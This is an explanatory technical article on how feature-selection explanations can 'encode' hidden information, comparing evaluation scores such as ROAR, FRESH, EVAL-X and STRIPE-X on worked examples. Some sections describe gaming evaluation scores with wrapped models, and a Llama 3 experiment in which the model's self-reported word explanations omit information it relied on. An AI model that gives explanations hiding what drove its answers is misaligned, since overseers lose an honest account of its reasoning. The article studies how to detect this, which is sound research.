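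The restriction to SUWR can also make explanations longer. Suppose the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are all equal. The bits selected by the circle rule always determine the label, since a 0 and a 1 together prove that the bits differ. The rule selects two bits for six of the eight inputs and three for the other two, an average of 2.25. To predict this label perfectly, SUWR must reveal two bits, and then the third whenever the first two are equal, which happens half the time, so it reveals at least 2.5 bits on average. The increase may often be small in practice, because SUWR came close to the leak-free optimum in the ten-bit test by Oosterhuis and colleagues.

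### Looking without leaking

SUWR avoids leaks by never accessing the hidden values, but the circle rule shows that this is not necessary. A program that applies the rule to 010 can read all three bits before it hides x₃. Nothing leaks, because the program would have selected the same features if x₃ had been 1. Oosterhuis and colleagues say a blind first step seems unavoidable, but their derivation covers only selectors that show exactly one feature.

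In *Non-response models for the analysis of non-monotone ignorable missing data*, Robins and Gill (1997) introduced "randomized monotone missingness", a class of models that closely resembles SUWR. In these models, variables are observed one after another, and each decision about what to observe next depends only on the values observed so far. Robins and Gill showed that other processes can also satisfy the condition, but argued that theirs was the most general physically plausible class.

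That argument makes sense for clinical data, where a test result is often missing because nobody performed the test, so its value could not have influenced anything. It does not apply to explanations, because a selector is a program that receives the whole input, including the values it leaves out, and the circle rule can be implemented in a few lines of code.

Gill and Grünwald's paper contains a full answer to the question behind the conjecture, at least when features have finitely many values and every combination of values is possible. A selector can be built from a list of explanations, with repeats allowed, such that every input fits exactly k of them. For each input, the selector shows one of those k, chosen with equal probability. Every selector built this way is leak-free, and every leak-free selector is a random mixture of such selectors, with the mixing independent of the input.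 The circle rule is a case with k = 1. A coin toss between always showing x₁ and always showing x₂ is a case with k = 2, because every input fits one explanation of each type.

This has limits as a practical method, since for coarsening in general the required k can grow exponentially with the number of possible inputs. When k is greater than 1, the equal probabilities can also be essential. For example, the host who tosses a coin between the two goats starts to leak if the coin is at all biased. The simple recipe of non-overlapping sets cannot produce some processes, but Gill and Grünwald expect these to be very rare in practice. The circle rule is not one of them, since it uses a single division into non-overlapping sets and needs no coin.

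## Weak and strong detection of encoding

Puli and colleagues use "weak" and "strong" to grade methods of evaluating explanations, not the explanations themselves. An evaluation method scores each selector, and researchers compare these scores to decide which selector to trust. The grade describes how reliably the scores penalize encoding. By the definition, a selector either encodes or does not, and encoding for even one patient in a million counts.

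### Grading encoding itself

Encoding can still vary in amount, which ENCODE-METER measures as average information. The requirement on a selector can also vary in strictness. A ban on label leakage permits a selector that chooses between a and b according to an irrelevant recorded bit. Oosterhuis and colleagues also ban feature leakage, which rules out this selector.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured a related quantity, how much information the mask alone carries about the label. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks and no pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. The masks came from standard gradient-based methods, which have no jointly trained predictor to receive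 a code.

The information in the mask does not measure the amount of encoding, because it ignores the displayed values. In the three-bit example, the selector that shows only the relevant bit encodes, but its mask reveals only c, which does not help predict the label on its own. Conversely, when exactly one of three features is 1 and the label is that feature's position, a selector that shows this feature does not encode, even though its mask determines the label. The 80% figure therefore does not measure how much the masks added to what the pixels already revealed.

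The rate of missed features that Ellinson and colleagues report does not measure the amount of encoding either, because a selector that always shows *a* also misses important features.

### The two kinds of detector

An evaluation method is a weak detector if no encoding selector can achieve the highest possible score. It is a strong detector if every non-encoding selector scores higher than every encoding one.

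Every strong detector is also a weak detector. A constant selector never encodes, so a strong detector must score it higher than any encoding selector. An encoding selector therefore cannot have the top score.

The inequality must be strict to exclude evaluations that detect nothing. In the earlier abstract of the work, Puli and colleagues required only that non-encoding explanations score "as high or higher", which an evaluation that gave every selector a score of zero would satisfy.

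Weak detection helps someone who can search all selectors and find one with the top score. It doesn't constrain the rest of the ranking, so it doesn't help someone choose between two imperfect selectors.

### Scoring what is left over

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) evaluates explanation methods with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with a fixed average value, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall suggests that the removed pixels were informative.

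The retraining is necessary because the unfamiliar look of altered images can be enough to make a model fail. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original model's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained model still reached 63.5%.

Puli and colleagues describe FRESH, a method from research on text, as closely related to ROAR. In their account, both methods predict the label from the features that the selector left out, but ROAR masks the selected features while FRESH deletes them. A selector scores best when the remaining features predict the label no better than a prediction made without any features.

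The selector that shows only the relevant bit gets this best score, because c and the irrelevant bit leave the label at 50:50, even for a model that knows which bit is missing. An encoding selector can therefore get the best score, so neither method, as described, is a weak detector or a strong one.

We can also calculate directly that ROAR fails strong detection. A selector that always shows a does not encode. It leaves out b and c, which predict the label with 90% accuracy when c is 0, so the average uncertainty about the label given b and c is 0.51 nats. The uncertainty given the features that the encoding selector leaves out is 0.69 nats, so ROAR ranks the non-encoding selector lower.

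Jethani and colleagues had already pointed out another problem with ROAR, which is that the retrained model can learn a code from the masks. Rong and colleagues showed that this can hurt a reasonable explanation's score. Suppose the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and the explanation selects the object itself. After ROAR removes the object, the position of the gap still reveals the label. Accuracy does not fall, so ROAR gives the explanation a poor score.

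To remedy this, they fill each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to recognise. They ranked eight explanation methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed filling value and 0.61 with the new filling. The new filling would not help in the three-bit example, where the remaining bits are useless with or without the mask.

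Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing an explanation without using the model or the data can often improve its ROAR score, even though such processing cannot add information about the model. They traced the effect to a bias towards blurry masks, which also appeared in Rong and colleagues' version.

### What FRESH originally did

In FRESH, from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), one model extracts a snippet of text and a separate classifier learns to predict the label from that snippet alone. The description of FRESH as a test of the words left over after selection therefore does not match the original method.

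Other researchers have used FRESH in its original form to evaluate explanations. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports that a classifier trained on the words DeepLift ranked most important in Yelp reviews scored 97.1 in macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the classes, while a model trained on the full text scored 96.9. Such a result shows that the selected words are enough for prediction, but not how much of the information comes from the words and how much from their selection, because the classifier trains on text that the selector has already filtered.

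The conclusion about FRESH still holds after the correction, but for a different reason. In the three-bit example, the encoding selector shows only the relevant bit. A classifier trained on its output would learn that the displayed bit matches the label 90% of the time, even if the input were a bare 0 or 1 that didn't indicate whether the bit was a or b. No classifier can do better with all three bits, so the encoding selector again gets the top score.

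### Why EVAL-X is a weak detector

EVAL-X avoids this problem because its predictor trains on randomly masked inputs and so cannot learn a selector's code. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it learns the probability of the label given the selected values alone. The score is

EVAL-X = average of ln P(y | x_v = u)

where the average runs over the explanations the selector produces and the labels that go with them.

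Puli and colleagues prove that this score is a weak detector, provided the probabilities are correct. The proof begins with the highest possible score, which a selector can reach by showing every feature. Any other selector falls short of it by

average of KL( P(y | x) ‖ P(y | x_v = u) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so the shortfall is zero only if the displayed values give the same label probabilities as the full input, except on a set of inputs with probability zero.

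If the selector has the top score, all inputs that receive a given explanation (v, u) have the same label probabilities, P(y | x_v = u). The average of these probabilities, which is the probability of the label given the explanation, is therefore also P(y | x_v = u). So the explanation gives no information about the label beyond the selected values, and the selector does not encode.

In the three-bit example, the selector that shows c and the relevant bit achieves the highest possible score, −0.33. The selector that shows only the relevant bit scores lower because the probability given the displayed value is 0.7, while the probability given the full input is 0.9.

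### How a size limit defeats it

Weak detection concerns only selectors that reach the top score, and reaching it in this example takes at least two bits. People often limit the size of explanations to make them easier to read. If the limit is one bit, no selector can reach the top score of −0.33, so the theorem no longer applies.

Three selectors that obey the limit have these scores:

- The relevant bit only: 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44
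- Always a: 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61
- Always c: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

The encoding selector has the best score of the three, so EVAL-X is not a strong detector. Puli and colleagues also prove that no selector limited to one bit can score above −0.44. Searching for the best short explanation could therefore produce one that encodes.

The predictor gives the label that matches the displayed bit a probability of 0.7 under both of the first two selectors, so it has not learned the code. The encoding selector uses *c* to pick cases where the predictor's guess is more likely to be right. It shows a bit only when that bit is right 90% of the time, whereas *a* is right only 70% of the time overall.

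A penalty of λ for each bit shown has the same effect as a strict limit. Because the predictor is fixed, the best selection can be found for each input separately. The best choice is a pair of bits that gives the full prediction when λ is below about 0.12, and no bits when λ is above about 0.25. Between these values, it is a single bit that matches the likely label, and every selector that follows this rule encodes.

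### Gaming the score

Hsia and colleagues objected in 2023 that encoding explanations could get high EVAL-X scores. They tested this on film reviews with the explainer that picks the words most characteristic of a model's predicted label. The model was right 92.5% of the time, and they counted encoding as detected if accuracy under the EVAL-X predictor was more than 10% lower.

With one word per review, accuracy under EVAL-X was only 61.5%, so the test detected the encoding. Accuracy was 83.7% with ten words, close enough to pass, and 92.4% with a hundred.

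Their second scheme used the EVAL-X predictor itself. The explainer tried the words in a review until it found one for which the predictor gave the desired label, then showed that word. This matched the original model's accuracy exactly, with one word per review. When the explainer had no access to the predictor, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it and took a majority vote. The resulting explanations with 50 or more words passed both of their tests.

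These results do not contradict the weak-detection theorem, because Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC, while the theorem concerns log-probabilities. In the three-bit example, if the selector shows only the relevant bit, the EVAL-X predictor guesses that the label equals this bit and is right 90% of the time, the highest accuracy possible even with the full input. AUROC is also 0.90, the same as with the full input, because it depends only on how the predictor ranks cases. Only the log-probability is worse than with the full input, because the predictor is 70% confident instead of 90%.

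Puli and colleagues also found in their simulations that several encoding selectors tied with the optimum on accuracy and AUROC, so EVAL-X with either metric can fail to be even a weak detector. The objection therefore holds for EVAL-X as researchers have often used it. It also partly applies to the log-probability version, because an encoding selector can still score highest under a size limit, and a predictor with badly wrong probabilities can give a perfect score to a selector that shows only noise.

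Hsia and colleagues also gamed two scores from ERASER, a set of benchmarks for explanations of text, without changing any explanation. One of them, comprehensiveness, measures how much confidence a model loses when the explanation is removed from its input. They wrapped the model in a program that recognised such incomplete inputs and reported almost no confidence in the predicted label. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one method from 0.18 to 0.89. With the wrapper, even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, more than any real method scored without it. This weakness differs from encoding because the manipulation is in the model, not in the selection. EVAL-X is not open to this manipulation because it uses its own predictor.

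### ENCODE-METER and STRIPE-X

To build a strong detector, Puli and colleagues measure encoding directly and subtract a penalty for it. Their measure is the mutual information between the label y and the indicator E_v, given the selected values:

ENCODE-METER = average of I(E_v ; y | x_v = u)

The average runs over the explanations the selector produces. ENCODE-METER is zero exactly when the selector does not encode.

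For the selector that shows only the relevant bit, suppose the user sees a = 1. The uncertainty about the label is 0.611 nats given this value alone, 0.325 if the selector chose a, and 0.693 if it did not. The last two cases are equally likely, so the average reduction is

0.611 − (0.325 + 0.693) / 2 ≈ 0.102 nats

The other three explanations give the same result by symmetry, so ENCODE-METER is 0.102 nats. STRIPE-X combines the two measures:

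STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

Puli and colleagues set the weight α to 20 in all their experiments. With this weight, the selector's score is −0.44 − 20 × 0.102, or about −2.48.

The table compares several selectors. The last one uses two extra fair bits, r and s, that are unrelated to everything else.

| Selector | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the relevant bit | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | No |
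| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 | No |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | No |
| The relevant bit only | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 | Yes |
| Whichever of a and b matches the likely label (a if both do) | −0.44 | 0.224 | −4.91 | Yes |
| r if the label is probably 1, otherwise s | −0.69 | 0.368 | −8.05 | Yes |

EVAL-X gives the fourth and fifth selectors the same score, although the fifth encodes more than twice as much. STRIPE-X gives them different scores and ranks all three encoding selectors below the others.

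Without encoding, the values predict the label as well as the whole explanation does, so EVAL-X equals −H(y) plus the mutual information between the label and the explanation. It therefore can't be lower than −H(y), the score for predicting with no features, which is −0.69 here. Any selector with a STRIPE-X score below −H(y) must encode, whatever the weight, but a selector with a higher score may still encode.

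In practice, both parts of the score have to be estimated. For ENCODE-METER, Puli and colleagues train a model to predict from the displayed values, sometimes with the label and sometimes without it, whether the selector would have made that selection. If the label changes the model's predictions, the selector encodes.

### The simulation

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on two simulated data sets. The first was the three-bit data with two irrelevant bits added. In the second, the control-flow feature was still a fair bit, but the other four features were normally distributed, and the label's probability rose smoothly with whichever of the first two was relevant. They built one selector for each of the three kinds of encoding (by position, by prediction and by a hidden control-flow feature) and compared these with a constant selector that always showed the first feature.

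ROAR could not distinguish the selector that hid the control-flow feature from one that showed everything. The inputs that each selector left out predicted the label with an average log-probability of about −0.69, the same as guessing.

Under EVAL-X, all three encoding selectors scored below the optimum, as the weak-detection theorem predicts. But the one that hid the control-flow feature scored about −0.4, higher than the constant selector's score of about −0.6. Under STRIPE-X, all three encoding selectors scored below −0.69 and the constant selector scored above −0.69. STRIPE-X ranked the selectors correctly on both data sets.

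### Dogs and cats

The image test used the same structure. Each image had a blue or red left half and two animal photographs stacked on the right. The label was the animal in the upper photograph if the left half was blue, and the animal in the lower one if it was red. Puli and colleagues divided each image into four square patches, trained on 8,000 images and tested on 10,000. Higher is better for every score in the table.

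| Selector | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The animal that best supports the prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The relevant animal without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The first two selectors do not encode and the last three do. ROAR gave two of the encoding selectors the same score as the best explanation, but it gave the position-based selector the lowest score, because hiding one colour patch leaves both animals and the other colour patch available to the retrained model. EVAL-X ranked the same two encoding selectors above the one that always showed the lower animal. Only STRIPE-X ranked both non-encoding selectors above all three encoding ones.

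The last selector scored −0.87, narrowly below the threshold of −0.69. Its scores imply an ENCODE-METER of about 0.023 nats, whereas an exact calculation gives about 0.216 if dogs and cats are equally common and always recognisable. The trained models thus detected only about a tenth of the encoding, and a weight of 5 would not have pushed the score below the threshold.

Puli and colleagues say they used a weight of 20 because it ranked the selectors known to encode below those known not to. The experiments therefore show that one weight can work across several kinds of data, including explanations from REAL-X and the language model Llama 3. They do not independently test whether 20 is large enough for an unfamiliar selector.

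### One weight for every selector

The theorem that STRIPE-X is a strong detector does not settle this either. For any encoding selector and any non-encoding selector, the theorem guarantees some weight above which STRIPE-X ranks the pair correctly.

The proof uses the threshold. A non-encoding selector scores at least −H(y). An encoding selector has an EVAL-X score of at most −H(y | x), the best possible, and the distance between these limits is the mutual information between the label and the full input. The penalty only has to be larger than this distance:

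α > I(y ; x) / ENCODE-METER

For the selector that shows only the relevant bit, the right side is 0.368 / 0.102, or about 3.6, so a weight of 20 is more than enough. But the required weight depends on the selector's ENCODE-METER, and the theorem lets us choose the weight after seeing the pair of selectors. A strong detector must rank every pair correctly with a single evaluation, so STRIPE-X would need one fixed weight that works for all pairs.

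This gap can be closed if the inputs can take only finitely many values and each selector is a fixed function of the input. Each input then has finitely many possible selections, so there are finitely many selectors. With three binary features, each of the 8 inputs has 8 possible selections, which gives 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) selectors. Among the selectors that encode, one has the smallest ENCODE-METER value, and a weight large enough for that selector is large enough for the others that encode. The weight still depends on the data distribution, and finding it by checking every selector quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

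With continuous features or random selectors, there may be no smallest amount of encoding. For any given weight, a selector can encode so rarely that the weight is too small.

### A selector that rarely encodes

Suppose a selector for the three bits shows c and the relevant bit, but drops c on a random tenth of inputs, chosen independently of the bits and the label.

The selector encodes because, in the tenth of cases where it drops c, its choice of bit reveals c as before. When it shows c, its choice adds no information beyond the displayed values.

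Its EVAL-X score is a weighted average of two earlier scores:

0.9 × (−0.325) + 0.1 × (−0.441) ≈ −0.337

ENCODE-METER can be calculated from the same explanation, a = 1. Given a = 1, the selector shows a alone with probability only 0.05, since c must be 1 and the selector must drop c. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 in that case and about 0.689 otherwise, so the mutual information between the label and whether the selector shows a alone is about 0.006 nats. Explanations of this kind make up a tenth of the total and the rest contribute nothing, so ENCODE-METER is about 0.0006 nats.

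With a weight of 20, the penalty is about 0.012 and the STRIPE-X score is about −0.35, so the selector passes the threshold of −0.69. It also scores higher than the non-encoding selectors that always show a (−0.61) or always show c (−0.69). STRIPE-X with this weight is therefore not a strong detector when such selectors are allowed.

ENCODE-METER is so small because, when encoding is rare, the encoding explanations occur less often and each one also has lower mutual information, since E_v is almost always 0. Making the encoding ten times rarer reduces ENCODE-METER about a hundredfold. The weight needed to push the score below −0.69 therefore grows as encoding gets rarer, and no single weight works for every rate. It is about 590 if the selector drops c for a tenth of inputs, and about 63,000 if it does so for a hundredth.

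Forbidding random selectors does not remove the problem if the data contain a continuous feature irrelevant to the label. A selector could drop c whenever that feature was above some cutoff, and a high enough cutoff would make this as rare as desired. The second simulated data set has two features that could be used this way.

It is debatable whether this selector should rank below one that always shows c. Nine times out of ten, it gives the user everything needed for the best possible prediction, while c alone is no help. But strong detection requires any non-encoding selector, however useless, to rank above any encoding one. With a fixed weight, STRIPE-X instead trades encoding against predictive power. At a weight of 20, each 0.05 nats of encoding cancels one nat of EVAL-X score.

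A rule that gives every selector with a nonzero ENCODE-METER a score below −H(y), and scores the rest by EVAL-X, would satisfy the definition exactly without a weight. Applying it requires knowing whether ENCODE-METER is exactly zero, and an estimate from a finite sample cannot distinguish zero from a sufficiently small positive number. In the cats-and-dogs test, the selector that showed the colour and the relevant animal had an estimated ENCODE-METER of about 0.002 nats, although its true value is zero. That estimate is more than three times the true value for the selector that drops c on a tenth of inputs.

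## The definitions applied to REAL-X and to words chosen by Llama 3

Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X in 2021 to prevent the codes they had found in jointly trained systems. Later researchers disagree about whether it does. In 2024, Oosterhuis and colleagues reported that REAL-X leaks and Puli and colleagues reported that it encodes, but in 2026 Ellinson and colleagues still listed it as a method that avoids information leakage. Most of the disagreement arises because these researchers put different limits on the size of explanations and mean different things by leakage.

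### How REAL-X trains its selector

Like L2X and INVASE, REAL-X has a selector and a predictor, but each has its own objective. The predictor trains on randomly masked inputs, in which a fair coin decides whether to keep or hide each feature. It maximises

average of ln q(y | randomly masked x)

The selector makes a separate random yes-or-no choice for each feature, with probabilities that depend on the whole input. It maximises

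average of [ ln q(y | x masked by the selector) − λ × number of features shown ]

The two models can train at the same time, or the predictor can finish first. Jethani and colleagues found that both approaches work about equally well. Either way, the predictor learns the same way as the EVAL-X predictor, so it cannot learn what a particular mask signals. REAL-X therefore searches for the selector that maximizes the EVAL-X score minus a penalty for the size of the selection.

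This blocks the kind of code that L2X used on handwritten digits. REAL-X classified 93.8% of the digits correctly with its own predictor and 86.7% with a separate predictor, EVAL-X, while L2X's accuracy with EVAL-X fell almost to chance. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. The radiologists judged only the regions they could see, so their ranking is evidence that the displayed values were useful, but it does not test whether the choice of regions carried further information.

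That possibility remains because the selector still receives the whole input. It can base its selection on features it leaves out, even if the predictor cannot decode that selection. The table lists the relevant tests.

| Data | Tested by | Limit on size | What the test measured | Result for REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bits | Oosterhuis and colleagues | Penalty | Error compared with the leak-free optimum | Lower error than the optimum |
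| Eleven features | Jethani and colleagues, Oosterhuis and colleagues, Ellinson and colleagues | Penalty | How often it showed the control-flow feature | 97% to 100% of cases |
| Five simulated features | Puli and colleagues | One feature | STRIPE-X score and agreement with marginal encoding | Encodes |
| Dogs and cats | Puli and colleagues | One patch | The same | Encodes |

### Ten bits and the leak-free limit

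The data of Oosterhuis and colleagues consist of ten independent fair bits in five pairs. The label is the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1:

y = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀)²

If one bit of a pair is 0, the other is irrelevant, so the useful features vary from input to input. Oosterhuis and colleagues trained and tested every method on all 1,024 possible inputs, so overfitting cannot explain the results. They changed the REAL-X objective from log-probability to squared error and ran it with four penalties. They then used linear programming to calculate the lowest error that any leak-free selector could achieve while showing the same share of the features, and compared REAL-X's error with it.

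REAL-X, L2X, INVASE and TabNet all had a lower error than this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two bits, even though no two bits determine it, so its choice of bits must have carried information about the label that their values did not.

It is less obvious how REAL-X could beat the limit with a predictor that cannot learn a code. The three-bit example shows one way. Without encoding, showing c and the relevant bit improves the average log-probability by 0.368 nats over guessing, or 0.184 nats per bit, and no other selection gains more per bit. A selector that does not encode and shows one bit on average therefore cannot score above

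−0.693 + 0.184 = −0.509

The selector that shows only the relevant bit scores −0.441 because it uses c to pick the cases where its predictor is most likely to be right.

A selector can beat the leak-free limit without encoding. The limit applies to selectors with neither label leakage nor feature leakage, and in the ten-bit data, feature leakage alone is enough to beat it. The table compares two rules for a single pair of bits. Both rules always reveal whether the two bits are 1.

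| Pair | Leak-free rule shows | Shorter rule shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | First bit | First bit |
| 0, 1 | First bit | First bit |
| 1, 0 | Both bits | Second bit |
| 1, 1 | Both bits | Both bits |

The leak-free rule shows 1.5 bits per pair on average, or 7.5 of the ten bits. The shorter rule shows 1.25 per pair, or 6.25 in total, and also predicts the label perfectly. The shorter rule has feature leakage, because someone who sees only the second bit can infer that the first is 1, but it does not encode, because a displayed 0 means that the pair adds nothing to the label.

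No leak-free rule can match this. Let f be the probability that such a rule shows only the first bit when that bit is 0, and g the same for the second bit. Both probabilities apply to the pair (0, 0), so f + g cannot exceed 1. Compared with always showing both bits, the rule saves one bit with probability f + g for (0, 0), f for (0, 1) and g for (1, 0). The average saving is (2f + 2g)/4, which is at most half a bit per pair.

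With a small enough penalty, an ideally trained REAL-X would learn the shorter rule or a variant of it, because its objective would then favor perfect predictions from the fewest features. It would beat the leak-free limit without encoding. With larger penalties, the best selections no longer predict perfectly, and encoding becomes possible. The experiment therefore proves that REAL-X leaks in the sense of Oosterhuis and colleagues, but does not show how much of the leakage was about the label.

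### Always showing the control-flow feature

The synthetic benchmarks seem to favour REAL-X. In the original 2021 experiments, it selected the control-flow feature in 100% of cases on all three data sets that have one, and the results in both later papers that used this benchmark agreed. When Ellinson and colleagues introduced correlations between the features, the rate stayed at 100% up to a correlation of 0.6 and was between 96.7% and 99.3% at higher correlations, though they did only one run per data set.

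These results are good evidence against marginal encoding, in which the selector follows the control-flow feature but hides it. They do not rule out other kinds. Suppose a selector for the three bits always shows the control-flow feature c, so its rate for that feature is perfect, but shows the relevant bit only when that bit is 1. This selector still encodes, because if the user sees only c, the relevant bit must be 0, and the label is 1 with probability 0.1 instead of the 0.5 implied by the value of c alone.

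The rate also depends on how many features the selector shows, since one that shows more is more likely to include the control-flow feature. On the first of the three data sets, 10.7% of the features that REAL-X selected were irrelevant in the 2021 experiments, compared with 41.9% in those of Oosterhuis and colleagues.

REAL-X's training objective rewards showing the control-flow feature when the penalty is small, because its predictor cannot infer that feature from the mask. The objective for a jointly trained selector does not reward showing it at any penalty.

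Jethani and colleagues chose penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 for the synthetic data based on their effect on accuracy. For the digits and X-rays, they kept the smallest explanations that lost no more than five points of accuracy. This rule allows some loss of accuracy in exchange for smaller explanations, and REAL-X can start to encode under that trade-off. So although REAL-X selects the control-flow feature on the synthetic data, it may still encode on the images.

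### One feature or one patch

Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X under a strict limit. On their simulated data, they allowed an explanation of at most one feature.

In this test, they searched for the subset with the best average log-probability for each possible input in the discrete data, instead of training a selector network. They did the same for the continuous data after rounding the inputs to whole numbers. The result therefore shows what the REAL-X objective rewards and cannot be attributed to a poorly trained selector. The selections matched marginal encoding on at least 80% of inputs, and the STRIPE-X score was below −0.69, the threshold under which a selector must encode.

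The objective did not lead to better explanations for the other inputs. In the discrete data, mismatches with marginal encoding arise only when a and b are equal, because the search can then pick either bit. The selector encodes regardless of which bit the search picks.

For the photographs of dogs and cats, REAL-X could select one of four patches. It chose the relevant animal and hid the colour in every image, as the marginal selector does, so it has the same STRIPE-X score of −0.87.

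Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X with a fixed limit on the number of selected features, whereas the original method penalizes larger selections. A penalty can also produce an encoding selector, as it does in the three-bit example when it is between about 0.12 and 0.25, but not when it is smaller. With continuous features, there may be no penalty that completely rules out encoding, because some inputs can have a relevant feature that improves the prediction by slightly less than the penalty for selecting it.

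Whether REAL-X encodes thus depends on its settings. Separate training reliably prevents the predictor from learning a code, which is what Ellinson and colleagues mean by saying that REAL-X avoids information leakage. But the definition of encoding does not mention a predictor, so a selector can encode even when its predictor has learned no code. Oosterhuis and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring that the selection reveal nothing about hidden features, and REAL-X can fail it even when its penalty is small enough to prevent encoding.

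### Words chosen by Llama 3

People can also get a selector without this kind of training objective, by asking a language model which words in a text mattered for its answer. Puli and colleagues did this with Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, using 10,000 artificial film reviews. Each review began with "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap, and ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". In the second case, the adjective for the day described the film.

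The ending is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective reveals the writer's opinion of the film. The prompt included a worked example of each ending and told the model to think step by step. It then asked for the sentiment and an explanation made of words from the review. The explanation had to contain as few words as possible but include all the words the model had looked at.

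An explanation that followed the last instruction would include the ending as well as the relevant adjective. The choice of adjective would then give the reader no information beyond the selected words themselves. But in over 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film and left out the ending. For a review that described the day as resplendent and the film as hollow, it selected only "hollow" when the review ended with "that is it". When the ending reversed the adjectives, so that "resplendent" described the film, it selected only "resplendent".

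A reader who sees only "hollow" cannot tell whether it describes the film. If the two adjectives were positive or negative independently of each other, and both endings were equally common, the reader could be 75% confident that the opinion was negative. Someone who knows how the model selects words can be nearly certain that it was. This is the same marginal encoding as in the three-bit example, with the ending corresponding to c.

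To calculate a score, Puli and colleagues kept only the reviews that received one of the five most common selections, 8,136 in all. The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and the estimated ENCODE-METER was 0.114 nats, which gives a STRIPE-X score of

−0.497 − 20 × 0.114 ≈ −2.78

The score is far below the threshold of −0.69. Any weight above about 1.7 would have put it there, so the choice of 20 matters little. The count of missing endings also supports the conclusion, and it doesn't rely on an estimated score. The score excludes the nearly one-fifth of reviews with rarer selections.

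The prompt makes it hard to say why the model left out the ending. It tells the model to include every word it looked at but also to use as few words as possible. These instructions conflict, and the second acts much like the size limit on REAL-X. Puli and colleagues did not report a version without the second instruction. They suggest that avoiding encoding may require an extensive search over prompts, or fine-tuning guided by STRIPE-X.

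The reviews are also unusual, because real reviewers rarely reverse their adjectives in a closing remark. Each text has only two possible endings, which makes the hidden information easy to recover. Llama 3 is several generations old, so the 70% rate is a poor guide to current models. The experiment still shows that explicitly asking a model to list every word it used does not guarantee an explanation without encoding.

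Developers sometimes use explanations from a large model to train a smaller one. Puli and colleagues warn that the smaller model could then learn to ignore inputs that the larger model relied on but left out of its explanations.

### Estimating ENCODE-METER from data

For the three bits, ENCODE-METER follows from a table of probabilities. For reviews or photographs, those probabilities are unknown, and Puli and colleagues estimate them with trained models. They start from an equivalent form of the mutual information:

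I(E_v ; y | x_v = u) = average over y of KL( P(E_v | u, y) ‖ P(E_v | u) )

This compares two predictions of whether the selector would choose v. Both use the displayed values, but only one also uses the label.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an EVAL-X predictor to estimate the label's probabilities from the selected values.
2. Train a classifier to predict the selector's choice from the same values, sometimes with the label and sometimes with a blank in its place.
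3. For each explanation, draw labels from the EVAL-X predictor and calculate the divergence between the classifier's predictions with and without the label.
4. Average the results over the explanations.

With an explanation that shows a = 1 in the three-bit example, a perfect classifier without the label would give a probability of 0.5 that the selector chose a. With the label, the probability is 0.643 if y is 1 and 0.167 if y is 0. The two divergences are 0.041 and 0.243 nats. Given a = 1, these labels have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the average is

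0.7 × 0.041 + 0.3 × 0.243 ≈ 0.102 nats

which agrees with the direct calculation.

The labels in the third step come from the predictor because the formula uses the label's distribution given the values alone. The actual labels of the inputs that received this explanation would follow a different distribution, in which y = 1 has probability 0.9, because the selection has already filtered those inputs.

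Puli and colleagues used decision trees for the classifier in the simulations, a 34-layer neural network for the photographs, and a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-2 for the reviews. A single classifier can cover all of a selector's possible selections, but it has to be retrained for every new selector. They also describe an alternative that avoids this retraining, in which a generative model fills in the hidden features in many plausible ways for a given label and the selector then runs on each completed input. The difficulty then is getting the generative model to produce realistic completions.

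ENCODE-METER is too high if the classifier fits chance patterns, and too low if it misses the label's effect, as in the dogs-and-cats test, where it detected only about a tenth of the encoding. For a selector that does not encode, any error must be an overestimate, because the estimated divergence cannot be negative. STRIPE-X then multiplies that error by its weight of 20. The selector that always shows a has a STRIPE-X score of −0.61, so an overestimate of just over 0.004 nats would push its score below −0.69 and make it look like an encoding selector.

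### When the predictor is wrong

The EVAL-X part of the score has its own errors, which can give a meaningless selection a good score. Puli and colleagues construct an example with four features. The second and third are fair bits, and the label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The first and fourth are random noise.

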